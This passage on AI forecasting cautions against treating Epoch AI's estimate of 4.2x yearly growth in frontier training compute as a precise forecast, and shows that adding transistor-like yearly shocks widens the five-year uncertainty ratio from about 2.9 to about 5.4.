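Later forecasts can still err by treating a precise estimate of past growth as an equally precise forecast. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grew 4.2× a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. It calculated the interval by resampling past models, so the interval covers uncertainty about the past growth rate but not future shocks. Over five years, the top of the interval gives 2.9 times as much compute as the bottom. Adding yearly shocks as small as those Farmer and Lafond found for transistors raises that ratio to about 5.4, and training compute could easily be less steady than the cost of transistors.
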